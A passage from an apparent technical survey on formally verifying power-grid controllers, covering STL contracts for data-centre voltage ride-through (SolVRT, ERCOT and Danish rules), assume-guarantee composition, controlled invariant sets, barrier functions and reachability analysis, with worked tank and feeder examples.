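G[0.15,2] v_g ≥ 0.35 ∧ G[0.25,2] v_g ≥ 0.5 ∧ G[0.5,2] v_g ≥ 0.8 ∧ F[0,2] v_g ≥ 0.9

If the assumption holds, the data centre owes three guarantees:

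- It stays connected: G[t_f, t_r] v_i ≥ v_trip
- It keeps drawing power: G[t_f, t_r] p ≥ μ
- It recovers in time: F[t_r, t_r+2] G[0, T_hold] p ≥ 0.9 p_pre

In the first formula, v_trip is the internal voltage below which the site's protection disconnects it. In the second, the floor μ is v_g × p_pre while the grid voltage is between 0.5 and 0.9 pu, and zero below 0.5 pu. The third has an "always" inside an "eventually", like the corrected recovery rule for frequency.

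Plain STL has fixed time windows and cannot refer back to an earlier reading such as p_pre. SolVRT therefore reads t_f, t_r and p_pre from one voltage trace and one workload trace and puts these numbers into the formulas. Each check covers one such pair of traces.

Suppose a site is drawing 200 MW when the grid voltage sags to 0.85 pu for 1.5 seconds. The table requires ride-through for up to 2 seconds at this voltage, so the assumption holds. During the sag, the site must draw at least 0.85 × 200 = 170 MW. Once the voltage is back above 0.9 pu, the site has two seconds to reach 0.9 × 200 = 180 MW. SolVRT's version sets no minimum draw between the end of the sag and that deadline. If the voltage stays at 0.85 pu for 2.1 seconds, the assumption is false and the contract no longer requires anything. The adopted rule is stricter here, because it requires a site's protection to ride through conditions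 beyond the table as far as the equipment allows.

The Danish grid operator's rule for large consumers fits the same template with other values. Energinet's *Consultation on Technical regulation 3.4.3* (2021) proposed it because some new sites were requesting very large amounts of power, and the first version, Energinet's *Teknisk forskrift 3.4.3* (2022), came into force in November 2022. For the same 200 MW site, the two rules compare as follows:

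| | Texas | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Least draw during the sag | 170 MW | 0 MW |
| Recovery after the sag | 180 MW within 2 s | 160 MW within 5 s, 180 MW within 20 s, 190 MW within 30 s |

Denmark also limits how far a site's power draw may overshoot as it recovers. A Danish site may run on its batteries for the whole voltage sag, while a Texas site must keep drawing power from the weakened grid.

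### What the translation changes

Writing the formulas exposed gaps in ERCOT's wording. ERCOT does not define how to measure the "pre-disturbance" level, which matters because the power draw of an AI training job can swing within seconds. If a site spends equal time at 100 and 200 MW and the voltage sags while it is drawing 200 MW, the floor at 0.85 pu is 170 MW based on the instantaneous reading but 127.5 MW based on the average. SolVRT uses the instantaneous reading. ERCOT also does not say how long a recovery has to last, so the third formula needs the holding time T_hold.

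The table of voltages also leaves open how to count the durations. SolVRT's formula counts each one from the start of the sag, so the longest sag that the site has to ride through lasts 2 seconds. If the durations were added one after another, starting with the deepest band, that sag could last 2.9 seconds.

The contract omits some parts of the adopted rule. ERCOT caps the current during a sag at 150% of the site's normal maximum, for half a second at most. Below 0.8 pu, it lets a site move its load to backup temporarily if the site returns to 90% of its earlier draw within half a second of the voltage returning. The contract also omits the ban on counting sags. SolVRT expresses "stay connected" as a condition on internal voltage, so it would not detect a site disconnecting because a counter has reached the third sag. Most of the load lost in 2024 disconnected this way.

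### From contract to optimisation problem

A data centre cannot set its internal voltage directly. It can set the active power P and the reactive power Q of its converters, the power electronics that connect UPS units and batteries to the site's wiring. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage nearby. But P and Q share the converter's rating S, in megavolt-amperes (MVA):

P² + Q² ≤ S²

A converter rated at 25 MVA and drawing 20 MW for its servers has √(25² − 20²) = 15 MVAr of reactive power left to support the voltage. A 40 MVA converter with the same load has almost 35 MVAr left. During a sag, the UPS battery can carry some of the servers' load, which frees more of the converter's rating for reactive power, but the site then draws less from the grid and may fall below the floor.

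SolVRT calculates the internal voltages with LinDistFlow, a standard linear model of power flow in tree-shaped networks. Unlike the DC model, LinDistFlow includes voltages and reactive power. Each internal voltage is the sum of the grid voltage, fixed multiples of the converters' P and Q, and a constant.

The STL formulas then become constraints on P and Q. The method divides time into short steps. "Always" turns into one inequality for each step. "Eventually" requires the solver to choose a step at which the condition comes true, and it represents the choice with variables that can only be 0 or 1. The whole problem is

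minimise ‖u‖ subject to ρ(φ) ≥ 0 and P² + Q² ≤ S²

where u is the list of all P and Q values, φ is the three guarantees together and ρ is their robustness. In other words, SolVRT looks for the least control effort that satisfies every clause at every moment. A solver for mixed-integer programs, which combine ordinary and whole-number variables, can search for an answer automatically.

The assumption allows infinitely many sags, so SolVRT solves for a sag that is at least as deep as any other at every moment. This sag starts at zero voltage, rises to 0.35 pu after 0.15 seconds, and continues up the table. It is the worst case for staying connected, but not necessarily for the floor, because μ falls as the voltage falls and a shallower sag requires more power. SolVRT therefore also tests constant sags at 81 depths between 0.5 and 0.9 pu.

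The controller measures the grid voltage every 0.02 seconds and solves the problem for a short period ahead, assuming that the voltage will not change. It applies only the first step of the solution and then starts again. This technique is called model predictive control.

### When no controller exists

If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, then no values of P and Q within the ratings can satisfy the contract for that sag and workload. This applies to any controller, learned or not, because the solver searches over the control actions themselves. The proof covers only the model, and it may not hold at the real site, because the network is not exactly linear and the site may have other options, such as the load transfer in the adopted rule.

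The positive result is weaker because SolVRT's solver is given the whole sag in advance, like a tank controller that is given the demand before it chooses the inflow. A real controller can measure only what is happening now. Advance information helps little in this model, where the internal voltage at each moment depends only on the inputs at that moment, but a real controller still has a delay between measurement and action.

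The test case was a 200 MW data centre based on data from a facility called Vulcan. It had 40 MW of cooling, two 20 MVA battery units and eight groups of servers, each drawing 20 MW through a 25 MVA converter. When the sag arrived at peak load, no controller could meet the contract at every depth from 0.5 to 0.9 pu.

To find out why, SolVRT drops clauses and solves again. If two clauses can each be satisfied alone but not together, they are in conflict. It also computes the highest power floor that the site could sustain at each depth while staying connected. A lower floor is always easier to meet, so the program can find this value by repeatedly halving the range. The results fall into three zones:

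| Grid voltage during the sag (pu) | What the site can do |
|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.90 | Meet all three guarantees |
| 0.62 to 0.65 | Stay connected or hold the power floor, but not both |
| 0.50 to 0.62 | Not stay connected, even with no power floor |

At 0.63 pu, for example, the floor is 126 MW. Staying connected takes 234 MVAr of reactive power, so the converters can draw a total of at most 92 MW, which is 34 MW below the floor. A site with these converters would not have this conflict under the Danish values, which set the floor at zero, but it would still have to keep its internal voltage up.

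The same halving search finds the smallest sufficient upgrade. Raising each server converter from 25 to 38 MVA restores compliance for every voltage dip down to 0.5 pu. So does multiplying the reactance of the site's connecting lines and transformers by 1.49, because each unit of reactive power then raises the voltage further. Changing the workload helps less. Capping the site's draw at 64 MW, 32% of its rating, would remove the conflict between the clauses, but the site would still disconnect below 0.62 pu.

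An owner should compare these results with the adopted rule before buying converters. For sites that complete their connection agreements between November 2025 and the start of 2028, ERCOT requires the power floor between 0.5 and 0.8 pu only "if capable". SolVRT requires the floor unconditionally, and the whole conflict zone lies within that range. The failure below 0.62 pu is more serious because the "if capable" exception does not excuse a site from staying connected.

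### The controller in simulation

To test a working controller, the researchers gave the data centre 40 MVA converters and connected it to a simulated 140-bus transmission system. They applied short circuits nearby and compared three approaches. In each run, protection disconnected the data centre if its internal voltage stayed below 0.9 pu for 0.02 seconds.

Without any control, a sag to 0.71 pu disconnected the site almost at once. Its draw fell from 160 MW to zero, which broke all three guarantees. The second approach was an earlier design that pulls the internal voltage towards its nominal value and subtracts a penalty for control effort. With a penalty weight of 5, the site tripped immediately, and with 0.8 it stayed connected for about a third of a second. With 0.001, it rode through the sag and met the contract.

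SolVRT's controller met all three guarantees when voltage sagged to 0.83, 0.70 and 0.54 pu, using roughly 70, 170 and 300 MVAr respectively. Its advantage over the well-tuned penalty controller is that the solver checks the clauses before a fault. The penalty design contains none of these clauses and provides no way to tell in advance which weights will fail.

These runs cover only three depths at one connection point, with none below 0.5 pu. They matter more because the proof does not cover the whole loop: the data centre's own P and Q change the grid voltage it measures next, but the proof treats that voltage as given. SolVRT also certifies one site at a time, so it would not by itself rule out a second wave like the one in Virginia, where sites leaving the grid disturbed those that remained.

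Current compliance tests have a similar limit. Slides from a June workshop by ERCOT (2026) describe running a model of the site through set voltage curves, including a shallow fault, a deep fault and high voltage. They also describe separately validating the UPS converter model against hardware.

### Replacing it with a learned controller

SolVRT's controller solves the optimisation problem afresh at every step, with the contract's clauses as constraints, rather than using a learned policy. An operator could train a neural network to imitate the controller's choices and keep the same contract, but no solver would then enforce the clauses.

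A verifier would then have to show that, for every grid voltage the assumption covers and every possible pre-fault draw, the network's P and Q respect the converter ratings and keep v_i and p above their limits. The recovery guarantee requires a check over many consecutive steps, including the network's own effect on the grid voltage. The check would also have to cover measurement errors and delays.

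Small errors could break the contract. In the simulations, SolVRT's controller held the internal voltage only about 0.005 pu above the trip level, so a learned imitation that was off by 0.01 pu could disconnect the whole site. With 38 MVA converters, SolVRT's minimum size, the hardest sag leaves almost no choice of P and Q. An owner using a learned controller would therefore need larger converters, or a proof that the controller is accurate enough at the minimum size.

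## How do contracts for components add up to a guarantee for the whole system?

SolVRT certifies one data centre at a time, but a grid connects thousands of sites, generators and controllers that affect one another. In principle, a verifier could put them all into one model and check every state the model can reach. Ransil, Hammersley and O'Sullivan did this in *Improving system resilience through formal verification of transactive energy controls* for a 13-bus feeder, a local line that distributes power to customers. For only two time steps, the model checker processed 17.6 million states, about 1.6 million of them distinct. Britto and colleagues' model of the eastern US grid has 21,697 buses. If each bus had just two possible states, the number of combinations would have more than 6,500 digits.

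A proof by inductive invariant does not need a list of states, but every possible step of every component must preserve the invariant. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, name this as the main reason invariants for large systems become so complex. They give each component a contract and find a smaller invariant for each one. Joining these invariants with "and" gives an inductive invariant for the whole system. Their examples are software protocols, including one from the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method could solve. They solved it with some manual help.

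Contracts also limit how much of the system's proof has to be redone after a change. If one controller is retrained and its contract stays the same, its owner has to redo only that controller's proof.

### Refinement and composition

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard definitions, in which the assumptions A and guarantees G are sets of behaviours within M, the set of all possible behaviours. G also includes every behaviour outside A. Adding these behaviours does not change which components meet the contract.

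A contract C₂ refines a contract C₁ if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

C₂ assumes no more than C₁ and guarantees no less, so every component that meets C₂ also meets C₁. Eiffel's rule for replacing a routine is the same idea.

Composition combines the contracts of several components into one for the system they form. For two components it is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂
A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (M \ G)

A system built from two components guarantees everything that each of them guarantees. It assumes only that both components' assumptions hold whenever both guarantees do, and its surroundings have to ensure this. If one component's guarantee implies the other's assumption, the surroundings do not have to ensure that assumption, and engineers say that the guarantee discharges it. This combined contract, called the composition, is the strongest that the system is certain to meet if each component meets its own.

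Sets of behaviours are usually infinite, so a program cannot store them as lists. *Pacti* (2023), a software tool for calculating with contracts, represents them as formulas instead.

### A building and a feeder

Suppose a large building can shift some of its heating and cooling to other hours, and its owner agrees to keep the building's load within a band. A second controller manages the feeder that supplies the building. This controller can move up to 100 kW in either direction through a link to a neighbouring feeder.

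| Component | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Building controller | Outdoor temperature is between −5 and 35 °C | Building load is between 200 and 500 kW |
| Feeder controller | Building load is between 200 and 500 kW; the other customers' net load is between −500 and 600 kW; the link works | Flow through the feeder's transformer is between −200 and 1,000 kW |

Net load is negative when the other customers' solar panels produce more than those customers use. The highest possible flow is 500 + 600 = 1,100 kW, which the link reduces to 1,000 kW. The lowest possible flow is 200 − 500 = −300 kW, which the link raises to −200 kW. The feeder controller can therefore keep its guarantee.

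The building's guarantee satisfies the feeder controller's assumption about the building load. The combined system then depends on its surroundings only for the temperature range, the other customers' load and a working link. Without the agreement, the feeder controller would have to handle any load the building's connection allows. If that load could range from 0 to 800 kW, the flow could reach 1,400 kW and the link would have to be four times as large.

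Now the owner installs a learned controller. If someone proves that it keeps the load between 250 and 450 kW at temperatures from −10 to 38 °C, its contract refines the old one and the feeder's proof still holds. If it keeps the load within the old band only up to 30 °C, the combined guarantee no longer covers hotter days. If the load can reach 550 kW, the flow can reach 1,050 kW and the feeder's proof fails.

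### When each component relies on the other

So far the feeder controller relies on the building, but not the other way round. Now suppose the building can hold its load at 500 kW only while the voltage is at least 0.95 pu. Below that, its cooling compressors stall and the load jumps to 800 kW. The feeder controller can keep the voltage at 0.95 pu or more only while the building draws at most 500 kW.

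It is tempting to conclude that both guarantees hold, since each supplies what the other needs. But "if the voltage is fine, the load is fine" and "if the load is fine, the voltage is fine" are also both true when neither is fine. With the other customers' load constant, the voltage might be

V = 1.02 − P/10,000

where P is the building's load in kW. A load of 500 kW gives 0.97 pu, at which the building can hold 500 kW. A load of 800 kW gives 0.94 pu, at which the compressors stall and the load is 800 kW. Both situations fit the equation and both contracts.

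The repair is to make each guarantee last one step longer than the assumption behind it:

if A holds at steps 0 to k, then G holds at steps 0 to k + 1

Each guarantee must also hold at step 0 without any assumption. Both then hold at every later step by induction, because one can fail only if the other failed at an earlier step.

In a loop of two components, the argument needs a delay on only one side. Voltage responds to load almost instantly, so the feeder cannot keep its guarantee for an extra minute after the load jumps. But if the building can hold its load for one minute after the voltage drops, guarantees that hold in one minute will still hold in the next. This is a demanding requirement, and the building fails it if its compressors stall within a tenth of a second. The argument also requires both guarantees to hold at the start. If a fault pushes the feeder into the state with 800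 kW and 0.94 pu, these contracts do not ensure that it recovers.

Continuous time has no "next step", which makes the problem subtler. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) distinguishes weak satisfaction, where the guarantee holds as long as the assumption does, from strong satisfaction, where it holds slightly longer. Weak satisfaction is enough for a chain of components, but generally not for a feedback loop. A small mathematical example shows why. Let x and y both start at zero and follow

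dx/dt = √y and dy/dt = √x

As long as y stays at zero, so does x, and vice versa. Yet x = y = t²/4 solves both equations, so the two quantities can leave zero at the same moment. This is possible because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) points to a counterexample with equations of this kind to explain why the system-wide conclusion needs its own proof. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) restores the step-by-step argument by dividing time into intervals of fixed length δ and carrying the guarantee from each interval to the next.

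### Computing contracts that fit together

An operator usually knows what each component should achieve, but not how much disturbance it can tolerate from its neighbours. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, compute this tolerance from the component's resilience, which is the largest disturbance under which all its possible trajectories still satisfy its specification. STL robustness, by contrast, is the margin by which one particular signal satisfies or violates a specification.

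For two components, the method goes back and forth between them. A constructed example with two neighbouring microgrids shows the procedure. Their voltage deviations x₁ and x₂, in volts, must each stay within 10 V of zero, and they change at each step according to

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂
x₂′ = 0.6x₂ + 0.25x₁

1. In the worst case, microgrid 1 starts at 10 V, of which 5 V remain after one step. It can therefore tolerate another 5 V from its neighbour.
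2. The neighbour contributes 0.8x₂, so x₂ must stay within 5/0.8 = 6.25 V. This becomes microgrid 2's new limit.
3. From 6.25 V, microgrid 2 retains 3.75 V after one step and can tolerate another 2.5 V.
4. Microgrid 1 contributes 0.25x₁, so x₁ must stay within 10 V. That was already its limit, so the procedure stops.

Microgrid 2 must thus keep a tighter limit than its own specification requires. With the original limits, microgrid 1 could have reached 5 + 8 = 13 V. The procedure does not always end. If the factor 0.25 were 0.5, both limits would halve in every round, and the procedure would not find a useful contract because none exists when the deviations can grow without bound.

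Monir and colleagues prove that the contracts are correct if the procedure stops. For two components, they also prove that the assumptions are the largest that treat disturbances in all directions alike. With more components, an engineer has to choose weights to divide each component's tolerance among its neighbours, and the resulting assumptions may be stricter than necessary.

Their power-system example is a direct-current microgrid with two sources and three loads of 0.3 kW each. The voltage at every unit must be within 10% of 450 V at the fifteenth time step. According to the method, unit 4 could tolerate an influence of up to 75.66 V from its neighbours, but unit 5 only 24.73 V. In simulations from four random starting points, all five voltages were within the limits at that step. The specification covers only that step and does not require the voltages to stay within the limits afterwards.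 The method checks existing controllers and does not design new ones.

Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2018) had a similar aim in the earlier paper *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. They computed contracts for a microgrid from signal temporal logic (STL) formulas with adjustable parameters. When each component has only a few neighbours, the computation grows in proportion to the size of the network, whereas the number of states in a single model of the whole network grows exponentially.

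### A slow planner and a fast controller

Many energy systems have one controller that plans ahead and another that reacts within fractions of a second. In *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026) give the two controllers different kinds of contract. In their example, a battery and a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but reacts faster, supply a direct-current bus whose voltage must stay between 380 and 420 V. The planner sets a target for the battery current.

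| | Planner | Fast controller |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every 0.5 s | Continuous |
| Assumptions | The system ends each step close to the planner's prediction | Disturbances are bounded; the target changes only by a limited amount per step |
| Guarantees | The target changes only by that amount; the battery's charge approaches its goal | Voltage and currents stay within limits; the system is close to the target by the next step |

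The voltage guarantee depends only on the bound on disturbances. It holds for any target, even a badly chosen one, because a reference governor passes targets on gradually. The governor calculates how large the tracking error can get before a limit is violated. If the error reaches that size, the governor stops moving the target until the error has shrunk.

Reaching the charge goal takes both layers, and each relies on the other. The planner needs accurate tracking to make good predictions, and the fast controller needs targets that do not jump too far. Takayama and colleagues avoid a circular argument because the planner's limit on target changes holds even when its predictions are wrong, and because each target depends only on measurements from the start of its interval. The proof can therefore proceed one interval at a time.

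This works only if the fast controller settles before the planner acts again. The proven settling time was 0.43 seconds, just under the planner's interval of 0.5 seconds. In simulation the error settled after about 0.23 seconds, so relying on the proven time may make the planner slower than necessary. The voltage stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 V, and the battery reached its charge goal after about 3.8 seconds.

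The planner in this example solves an optimisation problem. An owner could replace it with a learned planner without redoing the voltage proof, but would need a new proof for the charge goal. The voltage proof is also limited by its model, in which the supercapacitor's current does not depend on its remaining charge and the limits on that charge are only soft. A real supercapacitor can no longer support the voltage once it runs empty.

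### Virtual power plants and local markets

Contracts for groups of energy devices predate the current interest in learned controllers. *Formal modeling and verification of self-\*, systems based on observer/controller-architectures* (Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) considers a virtual power plant, a set of small generators under common management, with biogas, solar and hydroelectric plants. A central controller gives each plant a schedule that respects its minimum and maximum output and how fast that output can change. Each plant guarantees that it will not alter its schedule, and assumes that the central controller will not change it without notice.

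A theorem then combines these local contracts. It requires, among other things, that no component's guarantee violate another's assumptions and that at least one valid starting state exist. Engineers need one proof per type of plant, and the result covers any finite number of plants, even if some join or leave during operation. The theorem also assumes there is enough power to meet demand, and ensuring this is often the hardest part of running a grid.

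Ransil and colleagues studied a local electricity market, which they call transactive energy. After the transmission grid fails, a coordinator proposes a price, each customer replies with the power it would buy or sell, and the coordinator adjusts the price until supply and demand differ by less than 50 kW. In one run, the price rose from 20 to 49 cents per kWh and settled at 47 after five rounds. They specified the market in TLA+, a formal language for systems that change step by step, and used the model checker to confirm that the procedure always finishes if every reply arrives.

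The price negotiation may never finish if replies are late. When two customers answered only every other round, the price cycled endlessly between 42 and 45 cents. Those customers changed their demand abruptly at those prices, by more than the 50 kW tolerance. Checking each customer's replies would not have revealed the fault, because the fault lay in their timing. Ransil and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that customers submit their whole demand curve at once so that the coordinator does not have to keep asking.

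### Conservatism and missing physics

Composing contracts usually gives a more cautious guarantee than the real system requires. The feeder controller in the building example has to assume that the building and the other customers peak together. But the building might draw at least 400 kW at midday, when the solar surplus is greatest, and at most 300 kW in the evening, when the other customers peak. The flow would then be at least −100 kW at midday and at most 900 kW in the evening, and the feeder would not need its link at either time. Separate contracts for midday and evening would capture this, but the building's owner would have to prove and keep more detailed guarantees.

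A more serious problem arises when components interact in a way that no contract covers. The original contracts for the building and the feeder left out voltage. The proof that combined them was correct, but on a real feeder a voltage drop could stall the compressors and push the load over its limit.

Software is easier to divide into separate components than a power grid is. Dardik and Kang's rule for combining components requires that they share no state variables, so they affect one another only through shared actions. Programmers can often arrange this. On a grid, however, every device shares the frequency, and neighbouring devices affect each other's voltage. An engineer can treat the network as another component, but then somebody has to prove a contract for the network, including its nonlinear physics.

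The second wave of disconnections in Virginia in July 2026 followed a rise in voltage, so site contracts limited to voltage dips would not have covered it.

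## When does an invariant hold for good and not only at the next step?

The water tank's contract is inductive because the pump can switch to any inflow between 0 and 200 m³/h at the start of each hour. Many pumps and generators cannot change their output that quickly. Suppose the tank's inflow can change by at most 50 m³/h from one hour to the next. The level must still be between 1 and 5 m, and demand is still between 50 and 150 m³/h.

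Now suppose the level is 2.0 m and the pump is off. The controller can raise the inflow to at most 50 m³/h in the first hour. If demand is 150 m³/h, the level falls to 1.0 m, which is still within the limits. In the next hour the inflow can reach only 100 m³/h, and at the same demand the level falls to 0.5 m. No controller, learned or not, could keep the level within the limits from that starting point at that demand.

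The safe set contains every state within the limits, so it includes 2.0 m with the pump off. In a controlled invariant set, each state must have some permitted action that keeps the system inside the set, whatever the disturbance. If the set also lies within the limits, the controller can keep the system within them for ever. A controller that always chooses an action that keeps the system in the set makes the set an inductive invariant.

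### Levels that are safe for good

With the new limit on the pump, what is safe now depends on the inflow in the last hour as well as the water level.

To stop the level from falling at the highest demand, the inflow has to reach 150 m³/h. After an hour at 100 m³/h or more, the controller can raise it to 150 at once, so a level of 1.0 m is enough. After an hour at 50 m³/h, the inflow must first stay at 100 for an hour, during which the level may drop by 0.5 m, so the minimum is 1.5 m. After an hour with the pump off, the inflow must stay at 50 for an hour and then at 100 for another. The level may drop by 1.0 m in the first hour and 0.5 m in the second, so the minimum is 2.5 m.

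The upper limits mirror the lower ones. At the lowest demand, the inflow must fall to 50 m³/h to stop the level from rising. From 200 m³/h this takes three steps, during which the level may rise by 1.0 m in the first, 0.5 m in the second and 0 m in the third.

| Inflow in the last hour (m³/h) | Lowest safe level (m) | Highest safe level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
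| 150 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The postcondition also becomes stricter. At 3.0 m with the pump off, the original contract allowed any inflow, including zero. But another hour without pumping could leave the level at 1.5 m, a metre below the new minimum, so the controller must now pump roughly 33 m³/h or more. It may leave the pump off for another hour only if the level is at least 4.0 m, which gives a learned controller less freedom to wait for cheap electricity.

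### Working backwards from the limits

The same calculation works for any plant with linear equations, at least in principle. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, describe a plant whose next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u the control input, w a disturbance from a known set W, and A and B are fixed matrices. For a set of states R, they define

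pre(R) = {x : some permitted u gives Ax + Bu + w ∈ R for every w ∈ W}

These are the states from which the controller can reach R in one step despite the disturbance. An iteration due to Bertsekas starts from the safe set X and repeatedly removes states:

R₀ = X, Rᵢ₊₁ = pre(Rᵢ) ∩ X

From a state in R₁ the controller can keep the limits for one more step, from a state in R₂ for two more, and so on. For the tank, the lowest permitted levels in metres develop as follows:

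| Inflow in the last hour (m³/h) | R₀ | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 or more | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

R₃ equals R₂, so the iteration can stop. When two consecutive sets are equal, that set is the largest controlled invariant set within the limits. Stopping at R₁ would be a mistake, because it still includes 2.0 m with the pump off. Rungger and Tabuada point out that the intermediate sets are not, in general, invariant.

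The final set also gives the weakest possible postcondition, which requires the controller to choose a u for which the next state lies in the set, whatever the disturbance. It is the weakest because every controller that keeps the system within its limits for good already satisfies it.

The iteration may never stop, even when there are no disturbances and the limits form an ordinary flat-sided region around the target state. Rungger and Tabuada therefore require the next state to land at least a small distance ρ inside the current set. After finitely many steps, the set then changes so little that the margin ρ makes the result invariant. This set may leave out some safe states, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of iterations.

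Other methods reduce computation in similar ways. *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (2018) uses convex optimisation for linear systems with many variables. It avoids a demanding set calculation at every step by testing a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for invariance. For nonlinear plants, *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) encloses the possible next states in flat-sided regions that are slightly too large.

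### Barrier functions

Instead of computing a set, an engineer can propose one and prove that it is invariant. The engineer chooses a function b of the state that is zero on the boundary of the proposed set, positive inside and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this approach to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a plant that changes continuously, and a smooth b whose slope is not zero at the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when

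db/dt ≥ 0 wherever b = 0

A system that starts inside would have to cross the boundary to leave, and at the boundary b is not decreasing.

A barrier certificate applies a similar idea to a plant with a fixed controller. It is a function B that is at most zero in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases:

dB/dt ≤ 0

Since B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, the system never reaches an unsafe state. This proves safety for infinitely many trajectories without calculating any of them.

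A control barrier function leaves the choice of controller open. In every state, some permitted input must satisfy

db/dt ≥ −α(b)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If α(b) = kb, then b can fall no faster than b(0)e^(−kt), which never reaches zero.

For the original tank, without the limit on changes in inflow, the lower barrier is b = h − 1. With k = 1 per hour and the highest demand, the condition becomes

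(u − 150)/100 ≥ −(h − 1), which gives u ≥ 250 − 100h

This is the lower limit in the original contract, and b = 5 − h gives the upper one. With k = 2, the controller could pump as little as 50 m³/h at 1.5 m. That is safe if it adjusts the inflow continuously, but an hourly controller would hold the inflow at 50 m³/h for the whole hour while the level sank to 0.5 m.

The condition also helps the system recover from small errors. If a faulty reading lets the level fall to 0.9 m, the formula requires an inflow of at least 160 m³/h, which exceeds the highest demand, so the level rises again. Ames and colleagues prove this property for control barrier functions in general.

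A safety filter can enforce the condition on any controller, including a learned one. It takes the proposed input u_nom and solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to db/dt ≥ −α(b)

so it changes the proposal only when necessary. Such filters are a kind of shield, which a later section covers.

A candidate b fails if the set where b ≥ 0 contains unsafe states, or states where no permitted input satisfies the condition. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) guards against the second problem by requiring an explicit control rule that stays within the input limits throughout the set.

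When input limits make it impossible to keep the system within the full safe set, Ames and colleagues suggest building b from an emergency manoeuvre. The value of b is then the smallest margin that would occur if the controller carried out the manoeuvre from now on. For the tank with its sluggish pump, the manoeuvre against running low is to raise the inflow to 150 m³/h as fast as possible. Starting from 2.0 m with the pump off, the level falls to 0.5 m at the highest demand, so b is −0.5 m. Starting from 2.5 m, b is zero. The boundary b = 0 therefore reproduces the minimum levels in the table.

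### Reachability analysis

Where no invariant is available, an engineer can still try to prove that the system is safe for a limited time. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach during that time. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

Suppose the tank's level starts between 2.9 and 3.1 m, with a constant inflow of 100 m³/h. Demand may be up to 50 m³/h above or below the inflow, so the range of possible levels widens by half a metre in each direction every hour. After three hours the range is 1.4 to 4.6 m, which is within the limits. After four hours it is 0.9 to 5.1 m, which is outside them, so the guarantee lasts for only three hours. A guarantee can last for good if the range eventually fits back inside the starting range, because the same argument then applies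 again.

According to *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026), the method's main uses in power systems have been formal verification and transient stability, meaning whether generators stay in step after a disturbance. *Dynamic Polytopic Template Approach to Robust Transient Stability Assessment* (2017) compares the method with Monte Carlo simulation, which tries random starting points. Simulation produces scattered states, while the method calculates a region that contains all possible states. If that region shrinks towards the normal operating point, every starting point in the initial set is stable.

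The calculated region is usually larger than the true one, so a proof of safety is reliable, but a failed proof may be a false alarm. Many programs use zonotopes, symmetric flat-sided shapes that take little computation to transform and add together. *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (2020) also describes compositional versions, which handle a large grid in parts.

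### Why the standard barrier condition fails on a grid

Barrier functions need db/dt, and a grid's voltages make this awkward to calculate. A generator's speed changes gradually according to a differential equation. A bus voltage has no such equation in the usual models. Its value follows at once from the requirement that power in and power out balance at every bus. Engineers call such a mixture a differential-algebraic model:

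dx/dt = f(x, y, u) and 0 = g(x, y)

where x holds gradually changing quantities such as generator speeds, and y holds quantities such as voltages.

The feeder in the previous section is a simple case, with V = 1.02 − P/10,000. If the load P rises by 100 kW per second, the voltage falls by 0.01 pu per second. A filter that overlooks this link would calculate that the voltage is not changing and would do nothing. The remedy is to differentiate the balance equation as well, which gives

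dy/dt = −(∂g/∂y)⁻¹ (∂g/∂x) dx/dt

and to use this rate in the barrier condition. Zhang, Kazma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems*, developed the general theory. In their wind-turbine example, a standard filter reached a state where its optimisation problem had no solution, and b fell from 0.130 to −0.106.

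Kazma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Control of Semi-Explicit Differential-Algebraic Systems*, tested the remedy on a model with one generator and one load, whose voltage had to stay between 0.9 and 1.1 pu. Their barrier was

b = 1 − 10Δ₁² − 5ω² − 10Δ₂² − 100(V − 1)²

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the deviations of the generator's and the load's voltage angles from normal, and ω is the deviation of the generator's speed. With the ordinary controller alone, b fell to −1.22. A filter that ignored the balance equations still let it fall to −0.23, although it used inputs of up to 5.26. The corrected filter kept b at 0.035 or more with inputs no larger than 0.061. A negative b means that the system has left the certified set, though the voltage itself may still be within its limits.

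The proof that this set is safe is short. The voltage is within its limits when (V − 0.9)(1.1 − V) ≥ 0, and

(V − 0.9)(1.1 − V) = 0.01b + 0.1Δ₁² + 0.05ω² + 0.1Δ₂²

Squares cannot be negative, so b ≥ 0 implies a safe voltage. Sum-of-squares programs search for such identities automatically when all the functions are polynomials. Kazma and colleagues also give a sum-of-squares test for whether a suitable input always exists. In this example, however, they checked for a suitable input at 282 sampled points near the boundary and placed no limits on the input, so this part of the result is not a proof.

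### Commands that pass through other controllers

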